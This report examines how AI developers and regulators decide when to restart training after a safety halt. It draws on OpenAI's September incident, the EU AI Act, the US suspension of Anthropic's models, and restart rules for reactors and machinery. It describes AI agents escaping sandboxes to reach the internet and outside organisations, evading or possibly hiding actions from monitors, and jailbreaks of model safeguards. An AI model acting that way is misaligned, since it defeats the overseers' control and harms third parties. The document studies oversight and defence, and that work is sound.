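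A new run can still inherit faults from the discarded model if it trains on data that model wrote or on grades it gave other models' answers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model so that they can remove its influence. For the new run, this tracing matters about as much as the decision to retire the model.

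### Safety cases for starting and for restarting

The guidelines came out on 28 September, during the pause, and concern the safety case. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developing AI systems, which includes training them, as well as to deploying them. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments, estimates that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages and says it should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

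OpenAI described safety cases of this standard as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI companies would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They ask developers to clean up training tasks that reward cheating, to let copies of the model being trained attack its training environment, and to keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter later. Such records are especially useful after a halt, when investigators have to rely on them.

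The guidelines also partly specify who must approve a run. Several senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. Those responsible for the run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had begun to put the recommendations into practice. thezvi, who has long argued for many veto points, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. Under both versions, a restart is harder to approve than a halt.

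IT之家 describes one of the recommendations, a rule that pauses a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would not have helped in September, because the reviewer acknowledged the alert after three minutes and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A stronger rule would pause the run unless someone records, with reasons, that the alert is false. The Indian Express describes a system closer to this, in which the alert pages a person and pauses the run, though that system also depends on a working stop mechanism.

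An escape weakens the safety case that the company wrote before the run. Suppose the company had thought it 90% likely that its containment would fail in one run in 1,000, and 10% likely that it had misjudged something and the containment would fail in one run in 20. After a single escape, the chance that the company had misjudged something rises from 10% to about 85%. Resubmitting the same safety case with a line added about the repair would ignore most of what the escape revealed. A case for restarting must address at least five further matters.

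The case for restarting should begin with the cause of the fault and explain why each control that should have caught it did not. Investigators need intact evidence to establish both. In October, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued voluntary practices for incidents in AI training. Operators should preserve the model and its environment as far as the investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI). This can conflict with a quick restart, because repairing an environment in place may destroy evidence of what went wrong.

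Engineers then have to search beyond the halted run. AI companies build their environments from shared parts, so a fault that one agent finds is probably present wherever the same component or setting is used. If 30 workloads share a faulty filter and engineers fix it only in the one that raised the alarm, the other 29 will still have the fault after the restart. Engineers also have to search past activity, since other agents may have used the fault without setting off an alert.

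The case should also report how well the monitor and the shutdown mechanism worked. Before a system's first start, engineers can judge them only by their design and by drills, but a halt tests them in real use, and a failure in either needs its own repair. The agencies advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and limits on network access all work before agents restart. They also advise operators to resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, which leaves the choice of evidence largely to the company.

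Someone should test the repair by trying to defeat it. Repeating the original escape shows only that the original route is closed, and a capable model will look for others. Some faults appear only in real use, so the case for restarting should end with limits for the first hours of running, such as fewer agents, less access, closer supervision and a lower threshold for stopping again. If a remaining fault shows up in one of every 10,000 agent sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 sessions. The limits are therefore better at containing the damage from a rare fault than at finding it, so a first day without incident is a weak reason to lift them all at once.

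### How the September restart measures up

The table covers these five matters for the restart of 1 October. "Not reported" means that the news accounts of OpenAI's incident report and of its October announcement do not mention the matter.

| What a restart case should cover | What OpenAI disclosed | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | A gap in the environment's network restrictions, then confusion after the automatic stop failed | Why the automatic stop failed |
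| The same fault elsewhere | More cases of agents reaching outside services, some with underrated alerts | How many cases there were, and whether the search was complete by 1 October |
| The monitor and the stop | A prompt alert and a failed stop; improvements to monitoring and shutdown before the restart | Whether anyone tested the automatic stop on a live run |
| A test of the repair | Two independent blocks, and attacks by teams of agents on the environments | How many attacks there were, and what result would have delayed the restart |
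| Limits on the first hours | No internet access for frontier training | Whether training returned at a reduced scale or under closer supervision |

OpenAI's disclosures are strongest on the search for related faults. Mediafax reports that the company found a mistake in how some alerts had been interpreted. When an agent failed to get the information it wanted, the system treated its attempt to reach the outside as failed, even though requests had gone out. OpenAI's review of the long-running model described a similar problem, in which a command to kill every process was rated low severity after it timed out. In both cases, the agent's poor result made its action look less serious. thezvi wants companies to record a misalignment incident as soon as a model intends or attempts one, even if something prevents it. That would produce many more incidents to review, but it would have prevented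 this particular error.

To test the repair, OpenAI also set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the configuration of OpenAI's own services. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that these weaknesses "allowed agents to escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but had not yet released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If OpenAI had checked only that the September route was closed, it could have restarted training with these other routes still open.

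OpenAI says that either of the two new blocks would have been enough to prevent the September escape. That is a fair standard for the route it knows about, but the blocks give less protection against a route that goes around both, and the agents' attacks showed that such routes can exist. Summing up the attacks, the company reported no way onto the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This assurance is narrower than it may appear, because it allows for routes that are hard to find and for easy ones that the monitors would notice. The monitor noticed the September escape within minutes, but a noticed escape is only a small problem if something then stops the run.

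For that reason, the automatic stop is the most serious gap in the table. OpenAI says it improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before the restart, but because the stop had failed without warning, it also needed to be shown working, ideally on a run of the same kind with nobody ready to intervene manually. The company announced Control Room, with its 35-second limit, more than five weeks after training resumed, and it may not have been fully in place on 1 October. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI had a rule that closely fits the September case, under which work stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

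These accounts do not show who weighed the evidence. According to Infobae, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work, wrote on X during the pause that all use of the company's most capable models would stay stopped until it had strengthened its systems further. His announcement of that condition doesn't show that he had the final word on whether OpenAI had met it. The guidelines with their three kinds of senior veto were three days old when training resumed. OpenAI has since included safety cases among its new processes, but the accounts of the restart do not mention one. METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they had found.

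Cutting frontier training off from the internet was the firmest condition of the October return, because it limits what a model can do if its alignment or the monitor fails. The condition is also open-ended. In November, OpenAI still considered it the responsible way to train, and it keeps testing the barrier by having its strongest models try to get through. A staged return is a different kind of limit, in which the company would start with a few runs and add more as the evidence came in. OpenAI had worked in stages in August, with small runs before the largest one. In October it announced the return of both training and internal use on a single date, and if there were smaller steps that day or in the days after, it has not made them public.

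## Should a regulator or outside reviewer have a say in the restart?

OpenAI itself judged whether the evidence was good enough to resume training on 1 October, eleven days after its own controls had failed. A law could have required it to get outside permission first. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules in this area, but they mostly require companies to be able to stop certain systems and to report what went wrong. They include very little about restarting those systems.

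### What the law requires

Many of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI inside medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. The rule does not cover who may switch the system back on. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but the rule does not require two people to approve a restart.

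The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system immediately if the provider has reason to think that it breaks the rules. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 20 does not require the provider to wait for the authorities to agree that the corrected system is fit to return.

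The European Commission's *Article 73*, on serious incidents, comes closer to controlling a restart. The provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Retraining a model to see whether the fault goes away could count as such a change. The provider does not need the authorities' consent. The authority has seven days from receiving the incident report to take its own measures.

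General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding. For instance, if a company offered to keep a model offline until an outside laboratory had tested the repair, the Commission could make that a binding condition for restarting it.

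Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also agree to keep developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, as OpenAI does when it approves "continued development" under its Frontier Governance Framework.

The EU postponed some of these duties through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

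| Provision | Stopping or correcting | Reporting | Permission to restart | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Overseers must be able to stop the system | None | None | 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 20 | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls | To distributors and users; to authorities if there is a risk | None | The same two dates |
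| Article 73 | The authority takes measures within seven days | Within 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest incidents | None, but a duty to inform before certain alterations | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | The Commission may ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None, but binding commitments could set conditions | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |

The date for Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also gives, is a little misleading because the omnibus also postponed the section that defines high-risk systems. Until December 2027, the reporting duty may apply to few systems or none. Articles 14, 20 and 73 also concern systems that are on the market or in use, so a company that halts a training run on its own research cluster could usually restart it without any of these articles applying.

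California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. A report may prompt officials to ask about a restart, but the duty to report does not itself require a developer to get permission before restarting.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government decided whether two commercial models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, could return to service. No safety monitor had tripped, and Anthropic had seen no reason to halt the models, but the case is relevant because the restart decision was made outside the company.

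Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report and acted on 12 June.

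In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He imposed the requirement "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

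Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

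The legal basis was weak. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable with ordinary software. Under US rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the country is not an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code. Someone who sends Fable a question sees less of the underlying technology than that engineer could. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

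On 18 June, members of Congress also asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the statute sets for such controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

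The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June a letter from Lutnick let a list of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again, after what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls intense, daily talks. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. Until then the order had covered them too, including any who might have helped with a repair. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, but it went to a short list of known users, who are much easier to control than the public. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

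Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that under Lutnick's terms, Anthropic would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

It is hard to tell what evidence ended the halt. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily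 strong. If so, the halt looks excessive, unless officials were worried about something they did not disclose. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Unless someone states in advance what would end a halt, neither the company nor the public can judge whether the restart came too early or too late.

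### What outside reviewers can do now

Private evaluators are in nearly the opposite position. They get to see technical evidence, but they have no power over the decision.

After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They studied how the agents had behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their scope, according to the copy of their report that beSpacific (2026) posted. The outsiders who knew the incident best therefore gave no opinion on whether the repairs were good enough for a restart.

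On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reported that agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Training had resumed three weeks before the report. OpenAI may have heard about the findings privately before then, but the report came too late for anyone else to consider them before the restart.

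The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with a release. In six hours of expert testing, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around all of a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In both cases, evaluators had enough access to find faults but not to check the repairs, and a restart review consists mostly of checking repairs.

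OpenAI gave outsiders more access on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four assessors. thezvi describes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved copies of the model, records of what it did, and the monitoring logs. Transluce has six weeks to study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

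None of the terms that thezvi reports would let an assessor block a restart. The assessors' influence comes from what they tell OpenAI and what they publish, and both may come late. Apollo's work will take four months, while the September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that evaluators would have the same access as employees, but the assessors cannot read the company's Slack. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although a restart often depends on whether it does. When OpenAI resumed training in August, relying on new controls, nobody outside the company was responsible for finding out whether those controls worked.

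### Why a company should not be the only judge

A company that approves its own restart has the same conflict of interest as the owner of a single run, because much of the harm may fall on outsiders. The Straits Times reported that by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected with its agents. None of those organisations had a say in whether the work should resume. Engineers who have spent a week on a repair also want it to have worked, and they tend to test for the faults they already suspect.

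Someone from outside can question what the staff take for granted. Zinner quotes the safety case for the September run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. OpenAI had a detector for the kind of unusual traffic the model used, but had configured it to exclude the environment where the run took place. A reviewer without deep knowledge of the model could have asked which detectors OpenAI had and whether each was switched on for that run.

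Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, regards such failures as ordinary engineering problems. In an interview that Zinner discusses, he said that a company should find the cause, fix it and improve its process, and he welcomed outside safety auditors. Zinner replies that much depends on whether the auditors see the evidence before the company decides. An audit after that decision cannot prevent harm from the current restart, though it can improve the next one.

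Outside review would still be wasteful for most halts. Suppose that an unsafe restart does 100 units of harm, that a reviewer would catch half of all unsafe restarts, and that each day of waiting does 1 unit of harm through lost research. A five-day review is then worthwhile only if the chance that the restart is unsafe is above 10%. A one-day review is worthwhile above 2%, so a quicker reviewer would be worth using for more halts. These numbers are invented, but they suggest skipping outside review for routine false positives and using it after a real escape, a failed stop or harm to another organisation.

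A private evaluator needs the company's cooperation to get access, so one that refused a restart might not be invited back. There can also be commercial ties. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, an offer Goodfire is said to have turned down. It would be safer for a public agency to hold the power to object, as nuclear regulators do after some shutdowns, and for technical evaluators to supply the findings. The US government divided the work in roughly this way in June. By Kessler's account, CAISI was the part of the Commerce Department that assessed such risks, and the export-control bureau issued the order.

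### Objections to an outside veto

The most practical objection to outside review is that it can be slow. Commerce kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days over a fault that, by Anthropic's account, exposed no capability that other models lacked. An agency with a backlog could take much longer. The remedy is a deadline, and lawmakers are willing to set one for an authority, as they did with the seven days in Article 73. The deadline needs a rule for what happens when it passes. If the system must stay off until the agency answers, an understaffed office can hold a company up indefinitely. It seems better to let the restart go ahead unless the agency objects in writing by the deadline, with one short extension if it needs more evidence. A weak agency would then let some bad restarts through, but the company would still have reviewed each one, which is the only check there would be without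 the agency.

Critics can also say that officials know too little, since company engineers understand their systems far better than any regulator could. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique were right, the government stopped a product over abilities that were already widely available. That is a good reason to make an agency consult people who can run such tests before it acts, but a weaker reason to exclude outsiders altogether, given that the UK institute needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. The agency also has a narrower task than the engineers, who have to design the repair. It only has to check that the company has found the cause, tested the fix and shown that the stop mechanism works.

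Secrecy is a harder problem, because the evidence for a restart may include a working method of escape, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Companies already control what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety, and thezvi fears the firings will make other staff wary of talking to assessors.

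A reviewer can keep the technical details confidential, though, without letting the company edit the verdict. Apollo's terms partly achieve this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. For a restart, the reviewer could read the evidence at the company's offices and publish only whether it objects, on which of the required points, and what it could not check. Government secrecy also needs limits. The public could read the June order only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days later.

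A regulator also has interests of its own. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", and a government with that aim may be tempted to approve a restart too easily. It may also use a halt to get something else it wants. The June terms covered protocols for future models as well as the Amazon technique, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the government's voluntary scheme for sharing new models before release. A law could reduce both risks by limiting the regulator's objections to the fault, its repair and the monitoring, and by letting the company appeal to a court. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It did not think this case met that standard.

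Sharing the decision with an agency can blur responsibility. If the agency approves a restart and the system then breaks into another company's servers, the developer can point to the approval. Engineers may also start preparing for the inspection instead of looking for the next fault. A right to object is better here than a duty to approve, because an agency that raises no objection within a week has not certified anything. The law could also explicitly keep the developer liable. The developer should have to sign a statement of the facts behind its decision to restart, such as which stop mechanism it tested and when, so that the agency can order a new halt if any of them turns out to be false.

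## How do nuclear plants, factories and trading firms control restarts?

US nuclear plants need outside permission to restart only after some shutdowns. When a reactor shuts down automatically and its protective systems work as designed, the company that runs it reviews the event and restarts the reactor. If the reactor has exceeded a safety limit, only the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can let it run again.

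### Two thresholds in a reactor

The rule for nuclear plants is section 50.36 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, *Technical specifications* (eCFR). A safety limit is a bound on an important quantity in the reactor, such as pressure, that protects the physical barriers holding in the radioactivity. The automatic protection has to act before the reactor reaches that limit. Suppose the pressure limit is 100 and the protection acts at 90. If the pressure peaks at 93, the protection has worked. If it reaches 101, either the protection failed or the engineers misjudged the plant, so the company's own view that the plant is now safe counts for less.

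If a reactor exceeds a limit, the company must shut it down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and why it expects the repair to prevent a repeat. It must then wait for authorisation before restarting. Section 50.36 does not require this authorisation after an ordinary automatic shutdown, which engineers call a trip.

If a protective system fails but people stop the reactor before it exceeds any limit, the company must notify the NRC, investigate and take "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown. The section doesn't expressly require the company to wait for permission, even though the system that was supposed to keep the reactor below the limit has failed. This happened twice, three days apart, at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983.

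### The failure that nobody noticed at Salem

Either of two circuit breakers could shut down Salem's Unit 1 by opening. In each breaker, a small part called an undervoltage trip attachment responded to the protection system's electrical signal by mechanically opening the breaker.

According to *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), which the NRC's executive director for operations sent to the commissioners, an electrical failure on 22 February set off many alarms and knocked out some equipment and indicators. The operators took 20 to 30 seconds to work out the state of the plant, and the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. By coincidence, the automatic system called for a trip at almost the same moment, and neither breaker responded to it. The manual trip shut down the reactor, so nobody noticed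 that the automatic protection had failed.

The company reviewed the shutdown, as it did every trip, but it had no formal procedure for the review and missed the breaker failure, which was recorded in a computer printout of the sequence of events. The plant started up again, and on 25 February both breakers failed again. The operators again tripped the reactor by hand within about half a minute, but they took around 30 minutes to realise that the protection system had failed. The company found the earlier failure on 26 February, when questions from the NRC led it to re-examine the first printout. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, a reactor that fails to trip could rupture its cooling system or damage its emergency cooling badly enough to melt the core.

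The manual trip had made the first shutdown look like a success, so a reviewer has to check what stopped the reactor as well as whether it stopped. In OpenAI's September incident, staff also stopped a run by hand after the automatic stop had failed, but a delay of two and a half hours made that failure hard to miss. If a responder had ended the run within seconds of the failed stop, the fault could have stayed hidden until the next escape.

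Salem had also had warnings. A breaker on the plant's other unit failed a test in August 1982, and one failed to open during a real trip in January 1983. Staff then cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the attachments on Unit 1 as well, supervised by a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse. But they classified the work as unrelated to safety, so the quality-assurance department did not review it. The company also didn't know about Westinghouse's 1974 bulletins recommending preventive maintenance. NRC investigators listed the January work among the possible causes of the February failures, because improper lubrication may have corroded the parts.

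Two breakers gave less protection than it seemed. If each failed independently once in 100 attempts, both would fail together once in 10,000. At Salem both failed together twice in a row, probably because wear and poor maintenance had affected both.

The routine tests missed the problem too. Staff tested the breakers every week, but through the shunt trip, a different part that the automatic signal did not operate. They tested each breaker through the undervoltage attachment only every two months. Engineers at an AI company could make the same mistake by stopping a job by hand and concluding that the monitor's stop order would also work. After Salem, the NRC required plants with this type of breaker to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip too, giving it a second way to open the breaker.

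### What Salem had to show before restarting

The NRC's commissioners decided themselves whether Salem could restart, even though section 50.36 of the agency's rules doesn't expressly require them to when an automatic shutdown fails. NRC staff divided the work into short-term actions, which the company had to finish before start-up, and long-term ones.

The company fitted new undervoltage attachments to all four of Unit 1's breakers. Westinghouse had tripped each attachment 25 times, and plant staff tripped it ten more times after installation. The company's earlier test plan had allowed some failures and called for more trips if one occurred. The NRC's consultant objected that even one failure would indicate severe problems in the mechanism, and NRC staff told the company not to install any attachment that failed a test.

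Thirty-five trips without a failure show only that the true failure rate is probably below about 8%, which is a poor guarantee for a part that has to work almost every time. The staff accepted the new attachments also because the causes of failure they had identified were all related to age, and a new part had not had time to wear. A bench test of 1,000 trips through the undervoltage attachment would follow the restart, and the company had six months to set a replacement interval.

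The operators also had to improve. The company trained 56 licensed staff in sessions of about three hours, but the NRC sampled five exam papers and found that only one person had listed all seven steps of the manual trip correctly. Another trainee scored 93% on one exam and 73% on a different one, and the company averaged the two into a pass. The NRC objected that an average does not show that someone understands all the material. It wanted operators to walk through the procedure in the control room until they could do it. A restart review at an AI company could go wrong in the same way if a monitor scored well on average across many tests but usually missed one kind of escape.

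When the reactor restarted, the licensee had promised to meet some conditions but had not yet met them. In written answers about the case, the NRC said it was satisfied that "specific commitments from the licensee" had resolved the safety implications. Relying on such commitments is reasonable when the regulator licenses the plant and inspects it regularly. Nobody has comparable power over an AI training run, so a promise to finish a repair later should count for less there.

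### The review that follows every trip

On 8 July 1983 the NRC sent the whole industry Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", an event in which a reactor should shut down automatically but does not. The NRC wanted plants to make sure that the causes of a shutdown and the response of safety equipment were "fully understood prior to plant restart". The letter drew on NUREG-1000, an NRC task force's report on what the Salem events meant for other plants.

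Norry's *Supporting Statement for NRC Program Concerning Salem ATWS Events* reproduces the list of what each plant's post-trip review had to cover. The plant had to write down its criteria for an acceptable restart, who would carry out the review, and those reviewers' authority and required qualifications and training. It had to record enough data to reconstruct the event and have a method for comparing the plant's actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. It also had to decide in advance when a trip needed an independent assessment. For example, if the reviewers could not positively identify the cause, they would have to consult a competent group, such as the plant's operations review committee, before anyone authorised a restart.

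The list ended with guidelines for preserving physical evidence, in both hardware and software. A lack of preserved evidence had hampered the Salem investigators. Soon after the second failure, someone lubricated all but one of the failed attachments. The lubricated ones then worked, so investigators could no longer observe the fault in them. The remaining one was later damaged.

Under Salem's procedure, two senior operating staff reconstruct the automatic shutdown from printouts, recorder charts and interviews with the people on shift. If the review clearly establishes the cause and shows that all equipment worked as designed, the Operations Manager may authorise the restart. If either point is in doubt, the company investigates further, a review committee considers the results, and the General Manager decides. NRC staff asked why the General Manager did not approve every restart, since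 he was responsible for the whole plant. The company replied that he or his deputy would hear about every event and could overrule the Operations Manager, and the NRC staff accepted this.

The staff also checked who would stand in when the Operations Manager was absent, and whether that person was equally qualified. They found that the reviewers did not yet know how to read the computer printout properly, so an instrument specialist had to read it before each restart until they were trained. A plant can name a responsible person and still get a poor decision if that person cannot interpret the evidence. Many managers at an AI company would presumably have the same trouble with the logs of a long agent session.

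Later guidelines went further in dealing with disagreement between reviewers. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* based them on the best features of the plans companies had submitted. The team leader should be a shift supervisor or someone more senior who holds, or has held, a senior operator's licence. The second reviewer should be a technical adviser or an engineer trained to analyse such events. If either objects, the plant stays shut until the committee has reviewed the trip. The committee must also step in if the review finds a new safety concern, such as a fault that occurs much more often than expected. A series of similar trips can therefore delay a restart even when each one has a harmless explanation.

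The part of the nuclear system most worth copying is that the restart decision moves to a higher level when the cause is unclear or a protective system may not have worked. Reviewers can usually judge both points before they know how much damage the event did or could have done. The failure of the automatic stop alone would have sent the September restart at OpenAI to the higher level, even though engineers had found the gap in the network restrictions.

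Norry estimated the paperwork for all the actions after Salem, including the post-trip review, at 150,700 hours over three years for about 120 plants, or roughly 1,250 hours per plant. This excludes engineering analysis and new equipment.

### When the regulator has to agree

The NRC can also require its agreement before a reactor restarts after a serious event that exceeded no safety limit. On 20 March 1990, Unit 1 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia lost vital electrical power. Three days later, an NRC letter listed what Georgia Power had agreed to complete before restarting the reactor. The company briefed the agency on 9 April, and NRC's *Completion of Confirmation of Action Letter Commitments* records that the regional administrator agreed the plant could safely return to operation. Anthropic had no such list when the Commerce Department suspended its models "until further notice" in June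 2026.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demanded restart criteria from plants in Generic Letter 83-28. Six years later, *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined longer shutdowns over safety or management problems, including one at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It found that the NRC's own restart decisions were sensible but that the agency had no set criteria for making them.

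The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has a manual chapter for plants that need special oversight. Under the 2001 edition, a regional administrator sets up a panel for the plant and discusses with senior colleagues whether to issue an order or a letter specifying what the company must do to get approval to restart. The chapter's aims include identifying the actions needed before restart, verifying that they deal with the problems, and deciding when the special oversight should end. That last aim matters because a company may behave well mainly while the panel is watching.

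### Resetting a machine

Factory machines stop far more often than reactors, and a person standing next to the machine can often see why it stopped. Three international standards treat clearing a stop and starting the machine as separate steps: ISO 13849-1 on safety-related control systems, ISO 13850 on emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines.

When a worker reaches through the light beams that guard a press, the press stops. If the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, the press stays stopped after the worker steps back. Someone must then operate a separate reset control, which allows the press to accept a start command, and deliberately start it in a separate step. An emergency-stop button must also be released by hand where it was pressed, and releasing it allows a restart without causing one. After a power cut, the machine must not start by itself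 when the electricity returns if that could hurt someone.

ISO 13849-1 also places the reset control outside the danger zone, in a safe position from which the person using it can see that nobody is inside. If part of the zone is out of sight, the machine needs a special procedure. For example, the person may have to walk in, look around, press one button there, then leave and press a second button outside within a limited time. The control system should accept the reset only if the safeguards are working. Under the 2015 edition, it responds when the person releases the reset button, so a jammed or taped-down button cannot clear a stop.

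These details would be easy to adapt for software. When an Astra user lets a halted conversation continue, that single action appears to clear the stop and restart the agent. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, could similarly carry on after many faults by pressing one key. Astra could instead treat the user's approval only as a reset and require a separate command before the agent did anything. Engineers could also apply the power-cut rule to Control Room. After an outage, jobs that had raised no alert could carry on, but a job that a monitor had tried to stop during the outage should wait for a person.

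Seeing into an agent's danger zone is harder, because it includes every machine the agent can reach, every password it holds and every program it has started. Much of that isn't visible from the screen where someone approves the restart. One remedy, based on the two-button procedure, would be to have the system accept a reset only after someone has inspected the places the agent could have changed.

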